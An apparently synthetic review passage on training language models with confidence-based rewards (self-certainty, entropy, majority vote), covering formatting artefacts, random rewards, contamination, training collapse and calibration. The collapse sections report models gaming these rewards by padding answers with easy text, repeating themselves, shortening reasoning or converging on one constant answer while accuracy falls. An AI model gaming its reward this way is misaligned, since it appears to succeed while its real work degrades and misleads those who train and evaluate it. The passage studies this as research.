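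Zhang and colleagues showed in *No Free Lunch* that rewards based on self-certainty, token-level entropy and length-normalised log-probability all lower a model's entropy, at least for an idealised model in which an update in one context leaves every other context unchanged. A score that only weakly separates right from wrong responses can still raise accuracy, partly because a slight preference for right responses adds up across updates, while the random part of the score partly cancels out. Any preference the score has for length or wording adds up in the same way.

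Huang, Block and colleagues had already described self-improvement as sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2025). According to Zhao and colleagues, the reward in that work is the log-probability of the complete response, so it favours the most probable wording, which may not end in the most common answer. Suppose 600 different responses end in 12, each with a probability of 0.001, and one response ending in 9 has a probability of 0.05. The majority reward favours 12, whose total probability is 0.6, but the log-probability reward is highest for the response ending in 9. When Zhao and colleagues tried this reward on Qwen2.5-3B, responses quickly became shorter and the output degenerated, because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. Sharpening therefore explains early gains better when it applies to answers than to exact wordings.

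### From one question to a dataset

Suppose a model answers each of 70 questions correctly 70% of the time. On each of 30 harder questions it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. The table shows its accuracy in per cent as the majority reward sharpens its answers with β = 0.5.

| | 70 easier questions | 30 harder questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70 | 30 | 58 |
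| After one step | 94.5 | 5.5 | 67.8 |
| In the limit | 100 | 0 | 70 |

Average accuracy rises from 58% to 70%, although the model has learned nothing new about any question. Gains on the easier questions add 21 percentage points to the average, and losses on the harder ones subtract 9. With 30 easier questions and 70 harder ones, the same process would lower accuracy from 42% to 30%.

The 70% limit is also what the untrained model would score by majority vote, so training a model on its own majority answers gives it the benefit of voting in a single response. Van Niekerk and colleagues' results on GSM8K fit this explanation. The most confident of ten responses from the untrained model was about as accurate as one response from the trained model.

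Accuracy should then level off. Once all the responses to a question agree, they all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing left to reinforce. The theorem predicts a plateau at the original majority-vote accuracy, so the drop in accuracy that many researchers see later in training needs another explanation.

Accuracy can also end up above the predicted plateau. He and colleagues compared models' majority vote over 1,024 responses before TTRL, which rewards the majority answer, with their single responses afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vote was right 37.3% of the time and the single responses 48.9%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 50.8% and 68.1%. He and colleagues give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the figures may belong to an easier one, because Zuo and colleagues reported only 40.2% on AIME 2024 for the same 7-billion-parameter model and method.

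If the comparison holds, the most common answers must have changed during training, contrary to the theorem's assumption. The theorem treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update on one question can change the most common answer to another. Zuo and colleagues saw something similar in their AMC run, where the majority answers became more accurate.

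### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. separated the effect on the trained question from the effect on other questions by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on single problems. They picked 25 problems at random from MATH500 and trained on each for 100 rounds, with eight responses per round. They used length-normalised log-probability as the reward and trained with REINFORCE, which is simpler than GRPO and has no clipping rule. They then tracked the model's answer under greedy decoding.

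The greedy answer went from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in an answer that stayed right or stayed wrong.

In the three exceptions, the outcome depended on which response got the highest reward. On the two problems where the greedy answer ended up right, the most confident of the eight responses was usually right even while the greedy answer was still wrong. On the problem where it ended up wrong, the most confident response kept switching between right and wrong. Accuracy on sampled responses could still have changed a good deal on the other 22 problems, because a model that is right 60% of the time can move to 100% without its greedy answer changing.

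More surprisingly, training on problems for which the model's most confident response was mostly wrong also improved its answers to other problems. He and colleagues trained on six such problems, again one at a time, and tested each trained model on two problems it had not seen. Both greedy answers went from wrong to right. These same two problems had improved in the first experiment, so the model's confident responses to them were already known to be right, and general sharpening would be expected to help.

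He and colleagues found a similar result in a larger test. From DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, they chose 32 on which the model's majority answer was wrong, and trained the model to give its majority answers. One or two of these answers were correct at a few early updates, but none were after 100 updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. The rewards contained almost no information about correct solutions, so the model probably carried over something more general to the new problems, such as a tendency to commit to an answer.

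### Answers in the right format

Training can teach general habits, such as putting the answer where the marking program can read it. The prompts in most of these experiments ask for the final answer in a box, and a correct answer outside the box is marked wrong. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH500 by whether the answer was correct and whether the format was correct. Their counts cover 496 problems before training and 495 after 20 updates, and they match the accuracy of the run that used self-certainty as the reward.

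| Response | Before training | After 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right format | 260 | 288 |
| Right answer, wrong format | 31 | 1 |
| Wrong answer, right format | 169 | 204 |
| Wrong answer, wrong format | 36 | 2 |
| All right answers | 291 | 289 |

Measured accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3%, but the total number of right answers fell by two. The whole gain came from right answers that the marking program had previously missed. By update 40 the total had fallen to 261. (Zhang and colleagues print 235, but their own counts show that they swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

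Some responses had the wrong format because the model reached the token limit before it finished. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B calculated a product of eight sines. It found the correct value, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens, but then started checking the result by other methods and reached the limit of 3,072 tokens before it could write the answer in a box. After 40 updates with token-level entropy as the reward, it solved the same problem within the limit. The training made the model more useful under that limit, but the model could already find the answer before training.

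If the token limit fully explained the gains, they should disappear when models can use more tokens. Zhang and colleagues allowed 20,480 tokens on AIME 2025. After 20 updates with the entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B had gained 13 points on MATH500 and none on AIME 2025, as expected. Qwen3-4B also gained 13 points on MATH500, but its AIME 2025 score rose from 50.0% to 61.5%. This increase could be chance, since it amounts to about three problems.

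Low starting scores are common in this literature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, three of them on confidence rewards, and compared the reported accuracy of the untrained models with official or standardised results. Most of the papers reported starting accuracy well below those results, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than the untrained one did under a proper evaluation. Better prompts, worked examples in the prompt, a different sampling temperature or a more tolerant answer parser could have produced the same gains without training.

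Some of their comparisons give worked examples to the untrained model but not to the trained one, which they concede is not entirely fair. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt change that requires no training. Zhang and colleagues' own results contain a likely example of a low starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, started at 53.2% on the competition problems of MATH500 but only 26.5% on the school problems of GSM8K. Twenty updates with any of the three confidence rewards raised its GSM8K score to about 75%. Such a large jump on the easier benchmark looks more like the result of corrected formatting than of newly learned arithmetic.

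Formatting doesn't account for everything, though, because a format reward alone produced only about a third of RENT's gain.

### Does the model need to start out uncertain?

Zhang and colleagues proposed that a model's initial entropy determines whether confidence rewards help. Base models usually have higher entropy than versions trained to follow instructions. To get models in between, Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned counterpart:

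merged weights = r · instruct weights + (1 − r) · base weights

They then trained each merged model with self-certainty as the reward and followed its average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| r | Initial entropy | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.812 | clear gain |
| 0.05 | 0.828 | clear gain |
| 0.10 | 0.709 | clear gain |
| 0.15 | 0.489 | clear gain |
| 0.20 | 0.436 | little or none |
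| 1 (instruct model) | 0.377 | little or none |

The models that improved all had higher initial entropy than the ones that didn't. In a separate set of runs, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse from the start. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.0% to 82.1% after 20 updates with self-certainty as the reward, and to 73.2% with log-probability.

Entropy may not be the cause, however, because merging also changes other things. A model with more of the instruct weights probably also puts more of its answers in a box, which leaves less for training to repair. Formatting could therefore explain the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't rule out either explanation. Researchers could separate the two by comparing models that follow the format equally well but differ in entropy.

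He et al. found evidence that entropy is not a general predictor of whether sharpening helps. They trained a base model and a fine-tuned model from each of the Qwen and Llama families on majority answers. The base models had higher initial entropy but did worse. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and doesn't determine whether sharpening helps. Intuitor also raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so a model that already follows instructions can still improve.

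### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Some models improve even when the reward is meaningless, which is a harder problem for any explanation based on confidence. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with each of five rewards, keeping everything else the same. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| A response gets a reward of 1 if | Gain on MATH500, in points |
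|---|---|
| its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The random reward produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and the majority reward gained only 5.7 points more than the random one. TTRL, EMPO and RLSC all have prominent results on this model. Those results are weak evidence that agreement or confidence guided the learning, because a random reward would have produced much of the improvement.

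The random reward also beat the format reward, so the model must have learned something besides using the box. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes Python code as part of its solution and predicts its output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its responses. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 35.0% when it didn't. After training with the random reward, it wrote code in over 95% of responses. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58% of the improvement.

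Shao and colleagues then tested whether code was a cause of the improvement. When they made every response begin with a sentence proposing to use Python, accuracy rose by 15 points without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded the correct format only in responses without Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reward for wrong answers still improved its MATH500 score under the same restriction, so code can't be the only useful habit that training brought out. Irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could also raise the starting score considerably.

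A random reward changes the model in a consistent direction, which is surprising because its advantages average zero. Shao and colleagues proposed GRPO's clipping rule as a likely cause in the first version of their paper, and their February 2026 revision gives it as the explanation. The rule stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, say 20%, since the responses were sampled, and stops penalising it once its probability has fallen by that fraction.

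Random rewards and penalties cancel on average within those limits, but outside them only the push back towards the old probability remains. A token that starts at a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because that would take it to 1.08, so it can only cross the lower limit, where the remaining push is upwards. A token that starts at 0.01 can cross either limit, so the upward and downward pushes work against each other. On average, clipping therefore favours tokens that were already very likely, which sharpens the distribution without any information from the reward.

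In Shao and colleagues' experiments without clipping, code reasoning and accuracy did not rise in the same way over 650 updates, although individual runs went up or down by chance. Clipping can't explain all the sharpening under confidence rewards, because He and colleagues saw sharpening in their 25-problem study with an algorithm that doesn't clip. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipping under random rewards as mainly changing entropy, without using any information in the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, reports an argument that the clipping bias is too small to carry a learning signal.

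### Had the models seen the test?

Memorised test problems could also explain why Qwen models improve so easily. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this by giving models only the beginning of each benchmark problem. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of MATH500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Given only 80% of the text, the Qwen model answered 63.8% of the problems correctly. Qwen3 models gave similar results.

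If a model has stored many of the answers, anything that makes it commit to its most probable continuation could bring them out, even a reward that doesn't identify correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Results on uncontaminated tests support this. *Checking the Checkers* reports that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark of newly generated calculations. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that the rewards not based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

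*Exploration vs Exploitation* objects that its training questions are not among the listed training sources of Qwen2.5-Math. This rules out one kind of contamination, but if the model has memorised the MATH500 test problems, its scores on them can still be inflated, whatever questions it trains on afterwards.

Contamination also can't easily explain gains from training on text that contains no questions. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before those tokens, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. The instruction seems to have triggered a way of working that the models already had, and some of the random updates then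 strengthened it.

This also weakens the idea that only Qwen models respond to meaningless rewards. Shao and colleagues had found that their two OLMo-2 models improved significantly only with correct answers, and that spurious rewards nearly always failed on Llama models. They also often found no gain from TTRL outside the Qwen family. The studies used different prompts, checkpoints and clipping settings, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

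### Evidence for more than formatting

Intuitor provides the best evidence that confidence rewards do more than repair formats or produce the effects of random updates. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, rewarding self-certainty improved its performance, while random rewards severely reduced it. Random rewards also fell well short of the entropy reward in the RENT experiments on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. So for at least these two models, the confidence score contributed something that random updates did not.

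Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on programming problems with self-certainty as the reward and examined its responses to ten LiveCodeBench questions at different stages of training. At first, its formatting improved, and a smaller share of responses lacked valid code. Later, the model began to explain its reasoning in words before writing the program, although the reward did not explicitly require this. In the runs on mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench accuracy kept rising after MATH500 accuracy had levelled off. If the model had only been learning to use the answer box, both would probably have stopped improving at the same time.

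The transfer also worked in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. Training Qwen2.5-3B only on programming problems raised its accuracy from 67.3% to 74.3% on GSM8K and from 54.4% to 57.2% on MATH500. Training it on mathematics after that raised its MATH500 accuracy to 64.4%, compared with 61.2% for training on mathematics alone, although the combined run had 50 more updates.

Intuitor's seven-point gain on MATH500 with OLMo-2-7B-SFT is also hard to attribute to Qwen's code habit or to memorised Qwen data.

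These results suggest that rewarding self-certainty can strengthen useful habits, such as explaining a solution before writing it down, but they do not show that the models learned to solve problems they could not solve before. The programming gains from mathematics training also depended on the strength of the KL penalty. Counting right answers regardless of format, as Zhang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-3B, would show how much of OLMo's seven-point gain came from better solutions rather than from better formatting of answers that were already right.

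## What goes wrong when training continues?

In many longer training runs with a confidence reward, accuracy falls, sometimes to zero, while the reward stays high or keeps climbing. Researchers call this collapse. Depending on the reward, answers get shorter, text starts to repeat, or the model gives highly consistent wrong answers. If the reward only sharpened the model's answers, accuracy would rise and then level off once all the responses to each question agreed.

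### Accuracy rises, then falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on all of DAPO-17k, with 64 problems per step and eight responses to each. When they rewarded the majority answer, accuracy on three sets of competition problems at first matched or beat that of a run rewarded for correct answers. Accuracy later fell while the majority reward kept rising.

They varied four settings one at a time to check whether poor settings had caused the problem. The table gives the results for the majority reward.

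| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | Unstable at 0.6 and 0.8. Stable for longer at 1.2, but with a lower peak. Best at 1.0 |
| Problems per weight update, out of 64 sampled together | Collapse within 20 steps with 1. Most stable with all 64 |
| KL penalty | β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps |
| Responses per problem | Collapse within 180 steps with 32 and within 220 with 16. Stable for one pass through the data with 8 or fewer |

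The second setting controls how stale the samples become. If the system samples responses to 64 problems and then updates the weights once per problem, the last update uses responses sampled 63 updates earlier.

Combining the most stable settings postponed collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that tuning changes when collapse happens but doesn't prevent it. Self-certainty is a partial exception. Changing the number of responses or the size of the updates had little effect on it, and with a KL penalty it did not collapse, although it improved accuracy less than the other rewards. Those tuning runs lasted only one pass, about 270 steps, so they don't show what would have happened later.

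Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had already described this pattern for majority votes in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* Their self-trained models quickly rivalled models trained on correct answers, but with longer training they collapsed and gave the same final answer to almost every question. Giving a constant answer makes every vote unanimous, which earns the full majority reward on every problem.

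The timing also depends on the model. He and colleagues tracked reward accuracy, the share of responses whose majority reward matches the reward the correct answer would have given. It fell to near zero by step 40 for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. It stayed above 80% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning. Across seven models, those whose reward accuracy held up longer also tended to gain more from training on correct answers.

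In both pairs of models compared, the larger one collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter mathematics model from the Llama family collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that greater capacity makes a model more sensitive to wrong rewards. Two pairs are limited evidence, but they count against the hope that confidence rewards will become safer with scale.

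### How each formula fails

How a run collapses follows fairly directly from how the reward treats length. Raw probability, the reward behind RLSC, falls with every extra token. In He and colleagues' runs with this reward, the model became more confident and its answers became too short to contain the reasoning.

Dividing by length removes that penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 400-token solution has an average entropy of 0.3, and the model adds 1,600 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01. The average over the whole response falls to 0.07, although the solution has not changed. Repeated text has low entropy because a model can easily predict a phrase it has just written several times. In He and colleagues' comparison, training on either length-averaged reward, token-level entropy or length-normalised log-probability, ended in repetition.

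Zhao and colleagues saw the same two opposite failures. The plain log-probability reward shortened responses, while the length-normalised version made them too long. Rewarding low entropy did even more damage to Qwen2.5-1.5B, which after a few updates produced a single repeated character whatever the prompt. This model had often repeated itself before training, and the reward amplified that tendency. Qwen2.5-3B deteriorated more slowly. Over two passes through the data, the entropy reward raised its accuracy to about the same peak as self-certainty did, but accuracy then declined steadily and responses grew longer.

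Self-certainty and the majority reward degraded most slowly in He and colleagues' comparison. The majority reward degraded slowly because it depends only on the final answer, so shortening or padding a response doesn't increase it. The slow degradation of self-certainty is harder to explain. He and colleagues argue that moving away from a uniform distribution is a gentler objective than maximising probability directly. But self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so padding a response with easily predicted text should raise it too.

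### Does it help if the scorer changes with the model?

Zhao and colleagues observed this kind of padding when they scored responses with a frozen copy of the original model. Around the 100th update, the model in training began to add a second, already solved problem after its answer. Response length jumped and accuracy collapsed. The padding raised the average self-certainty of the response. For example, if 600 tokens of real work average 14 and 400 tokens of easy text average 20, the combined response scores 16.4.

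The same set-up remained stable with a live scorer, meaning the current version of the model in training. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a reward that changes with the model prevents this kind of exploitation.

It is unclear why a live scorer should prevent padding. GRPO compares responses to the same question, and the live model is probably also more certain about an easy solved problem than about a hard one. A response padded with an easy solved problem would still rank first, and training on it would make the model more certain of such padding. A live scorer may help because it only scores text from a model similar to itself. But Zhao and colleagues also saw live scorers fail in two ways. Their 7-billion-parameter model drifted into unrelated problems until they changed the prompt, learning rate and number of samples. When they used self-certainty directly as a loss, accuracy rose at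 first and then collapsed.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report stronger counter-evidence in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. When they ran Intuitor with a live scorer on MATH, Qwen3-1.7B's self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between updates 30 and 80, while its accuracy on the test problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero, while its self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40.

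An accuracy of exactly zero may overstate the damage to the model's reasoning. The validation runs cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and a response without a final answer counts as wrong. In one response that Lu and colleagues excerpt, generated with a higher limit, the last Qwen checkpoint used 3,641 tokens on a problem that the best checkpoint had solved in 2,691. If most late responses had grown this much, the limit alone would have pushed accuracy towards zero.

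Still, the longer response was also wrong. The problem involved the proper divisors of 284, which are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142. The model calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 off its list and then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. This response had higher self-certainty than the earlier, correct one. It contained many short multiplications, and Zhou and colleagues had found that digits have especially high self-certainty.

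Lu and colleagues also tested whether simple changes to Intuitor would prevent the collapse. In one run they gave a reward of 1 to the two most self-certain responses out of eight and 0 to the rest. Accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%, so the size of the differences between scores was not the main problem. In other runs they kept the original reward but randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the responses. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, and final accuracy was 0%, 3.1% and 15.1% respectively.

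In another test, Lu and colleagues sorted the tokens of each response by self-certainty and used the average self-certainty of one band as the reward. Rewarding the most certain tenth produced fast early gains in accuracy and a large later decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%. This suggests that the tokens with the highest self-certainty, such as digits and word endings, are the easiest part of the score to exploit.

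The severity varies a good deal, even within this paper. In a separate comparison of ways to filter responses, Intuitor's accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 62.7%.

Zhang and colleagues provide a closer check on the claim that Intuitor is stable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the same MATH problems as Zhao and colleagues, with the same prompt and KL penalty and almost the same batch size. The table shows the MATH500 accuracy (%) of this model and two others.

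| Model | Reward | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Token-level entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Log-probability, length-normalised | 52.4 | collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Token-level entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
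| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |

With self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-3B was less accurate after 60 updates than at the start. Zhao and colleagues had measured 61.2% accuracy after 58 updates, and accuracy stayed near its peak in their two-pass run. The two groups used different training software and perhaps different learning rates, but neither paper explains the difference in results. A live scorer therefore doesn't guarantee stability, even for the model used for Intuitor's main results.

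Self-certainty is not always the most stable reward. After 80 updates, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was still 11.5 points above its starting level with the entropy reward, but 5.5 points below it with self-certainty. The specialised mathematics model's accuracy had not declined by then with self-certainty. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's stronger knowledge of mathematics, though models of this kind also improved with random rewards.

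### Fewer second thoughts

Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose early in training because its formatting improved, but later fell because more of its correctly formatted answers were wrong. Between updates 20 and 40, the number of right answers to MATH500 in the correct format fell from 288 to 261, while the number of wrong answers in the correct format rose from 204 to 233. Almost no responses at either point had the wrong format.

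Zhang and colleagues think the model had stopped reconsidering its work. They measured how often 14 transition words appeared, including "but", "wait", "however", "maybe", "check" and "alternatively". These words tend to appear where the next-token distribution is spread out, because the model could either continue or reconsider. A reward for low entropy therefore discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B's responses, their frequency fell from 5.4% to 3.4% over 80 updates with self-certainty as the reward. In Qwen2.5-3B's, it fell from 0.7% to 0.3%.

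One example follows Qwen3-1.7B through training with the entropy reward. The task was to find the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by x² − 1. Before training, the model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it ran out of tokens. After 40 updates, it gave the correct answer within the token limit. After 80, it reduced the problem to 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5, wrote −5 instead of −13, and finished without checking. Training had apparently removed a useful check along with the needless ones.

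The timing fits this explanation only partly. With self-certainty as the reward, most of the drop in Qwen2.5-3B's transition words came in the first 20 updates, while accuracy was rising. In Qwen3-4B's responses, their frequency fell from 5.3% to 4.4% by update 20 and then hardly changed, yet MATH500 accuracy fell from 57.1% to 52.2% over the next 20 updates. The collapsed model in Lu and colleagues' example rechecked its wrong list again and again rather than rushing. So losing these words may contribute to the decline in some models, but it can't be the general cause. Researchers could test this directly by putting the words back into a trained model's responses and seeing whether accuracy recovers.

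### Why is there a fall instead of a plateau?

The plateau that sharpening predicts depends on training stopping once all the responses to a question agree, as it does under the majority reward. But a continuous score such as self-certainty or entropy still differs slightly between responses with the same answer, and GRPO keeps acting on those differences. Training can therefore keep changing the responses' length, wording and padding after the answers have settled.

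A small mathematical model by Lu and colleagues shows how such a score can first raise accuracy and then destroy it, even with only one question. Each response takes one of three routes, B, C or W, and only C is correct. The routes add 0, 1 and 2 to self-certainty. With GRPO and no KL penalty, the probability of each route is proportional to

starting probability × e^(sθ)

where s is the route's contribution to self-certainty and θ grows as training continues. The probabilities below are in per cent.

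| θ | B (wrong) | C (right) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| 2.19 | 24.2 | 51.5 | 24.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 25.3 | 72.7 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 95.5 |

At first W is too rare to matter, so the reward mainly moves probability from B to C and accuracy rises. But W has the highest score, so it eventually ends up with most of the probability and accuracy falls. This fall can't be predicted from the early rise. In a language model, W could be any rare kind of response that scores well for the wrong reason, such as a solution followed by an easy second problem. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it explains any particular run. In He and colleagues' 25 single-problem runs, only one greedy answer turned from right to wrong, so the effect is not always fast.

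This explanation doesn't work for the majority reward, which depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 30% of the training questions when training starts. If training only sharpened those majorities, reward accuracy would settle at 30%. He et al. instead saw reward accuracy fall below 1% in their collapsed runs, so almost all of the majority answers had become wrong. In any model that started with a reasonable share of correct majority answers, many of those answers must have changed.

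In He and colleagues' tests, training collapsed earlier with 32 responses per problem than with eight. If sampling noise were changing the labels, more responses should have made the labels more reliable and delayed the collapse.

Another of their experiments kept the labels fixed. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems, set the rewards using the majority answers, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. Agreement reached 100%, and accuracy on all three validation sets fell to zero. Training can therefore collapse even when the majority answers used as labels don't change. However, the responses also became extremely stale, and there was no matching run with correct answers, so stale data could have caused much of the collapse.

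A more likely cause is interference between questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes an answer more likely on one question can also make it more likely on others. Once it becomes the most common answer on those questions, the majority reward reinforces it. If this process ran to the end, the model would give the same answer to every question, as Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed models did.

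The best evidence for interference is an experiment on dataset size. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority reward on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, none of the runs on 32 problems collapsed and all of the runs on 512 did.

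Every run had the same amount of training, so the number of updates alone can't explain the difference. Repetition can't explain it either, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest. Wrong labels also don't seem to be enough to cause collapse, since the run on 32 problems described earlier did not collapse even though its majority answers were almost all wrong.

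He et al. suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model only locally. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on the training problems, and it reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. That is a small difference, given that only the model trained on 512 problems collapsed.

A simpler explanation is that, with only 32 problems, the responses soon agree on every one, so all the advantages become zero and the weights almost stop changing. A large dataset keeps supplying questions on which the responses still disagree, so the weights keep changing. Small datasets would then be safe mainly because training on them soon has little effect. Both explanations could be right. Counting the updates with non-zero advantages in each run would help to distinguish them.

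The best-supported explanation for collapse under the majority reward is that interference causes it and shifting majorities spread it. For rewards based on token probabilities, there is stronger evidence that models exploit length, repetition and easy text, and interference may add to the problem. No experiment has yet followed individual questions through a large run to see when the majority answer changes from right to wrong and which updates cause the change.

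If the causes differ in this way, a small dataset should protect the majority reward better than it protects self-certainty, and the available results point that way. He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 with the majority reward, and accuracy rose and then held steady on those problems and on AIME 2024. They suggest that this stability is why so much of the successful work, including TTRL and RENT, trains directly on small test sets. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B directly on five benchmarks with Intuitor. Average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 45.4% by the middle of the run but was back at 42.7% after 40 updates. The comparison is loose, because at least one of those benchmarks, MATH500, is about as large as the smallest set on which the majority reward collapsed.

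## Does optimising confidence make models overconfident?

Training on a confidence reward makes models more certain of both right and wrong answers, at least as measured by their token probabilities. Training on correct answers often does the same, though the effect was much weaker in a study that compared the two on one model. Few studies have measured calibration before and after training on a confidence reward. A model that gets more answers right should also be more confident, so rising confidence alone is not evidence of harm.

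### Three kinds of overconfidence

Researchers use "overconfidence" for at least three things. One is concentrated token probabilities, where the model gives nearly all the probability to a single token at most positions, even in wrong responses. Another is consistent error, where most or all of the sampled responses to a question give the same wrong answer. The third is overstated confidence in words, as when a model writes that it is 95% sure but is right 70% of the time.

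A model can show high confidence in the agreement between its answers, in its token probabilities or in its stated confidence without showing it in the others. If it reaches the same wrong answer through many different lines of reasoning, its answers all agree but its token probabilities may be spread out. It can also write "I am 60% sure" with a probability of 0.99 on every token, because those probabilities measure its confidence in the wording.

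### Calibration error and the Brier score

As a formula, the expected calibration error over N answers is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in confidence bin b. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right half the time, so its ECE is 0.40. After training, it gives every answer 0.98 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.28. The ECE has improved, although the model is now more confident in its wrong answers.

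Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, warn that ECE can fall during reinforcement learning simply because accuracy rises. They also report positive calibration error (PCE), which excludes underconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. But PCE can also fall because accuracy rises, as it does in this example, from 0.40 to 0.28. Mean confidence on wrong answers would show the change.

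With cᵢ for the confidence in an answer, and oᵢ = 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that if a share p of attempts succeed, always predicting p gives an ECE near zero and a Brier score of p(1 − p). In its tests on simulated household tasks, p was 0.201 in the early steps, so a constant guess would score 0.201 × 0.799 = 0.161. The untrained agent scored worse, at 0.229. Training the agent to predict its own success lowered its ECE from 0.277 to between 0.051 and 0.133, but its Brier score only to between 0.137 and 0.157. Most of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from learning how often attempts succeed rather than which ones will.

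### Calibration after training on confidence

The clearest before-and-after figures come from RLSF, in which van Niekerk and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer confident answers. They measured ECE on the probabilities of the answer tokens, so their results concern concentrated token probabilities. The table gives accuracy and ECE in per cent. PPO and DPO both train on the model's own confidence rankings, but DPO does not use a separate reward model. The last column is PPO with a reward model trained on human preferences instead.

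| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, before → after PPO | ECE before | ECE, own confidence, PPO | ECE, own confidence, DPO | ECE, human preferences, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiArith | 79.4 → 78.1 | 20.8 | 18.4 | 25.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7 → 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 | 38.2 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MultiArith | 98.1 → 98.8 | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.5 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, GSM8K | 85.6 → 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 | 17.4 | 17.8 |
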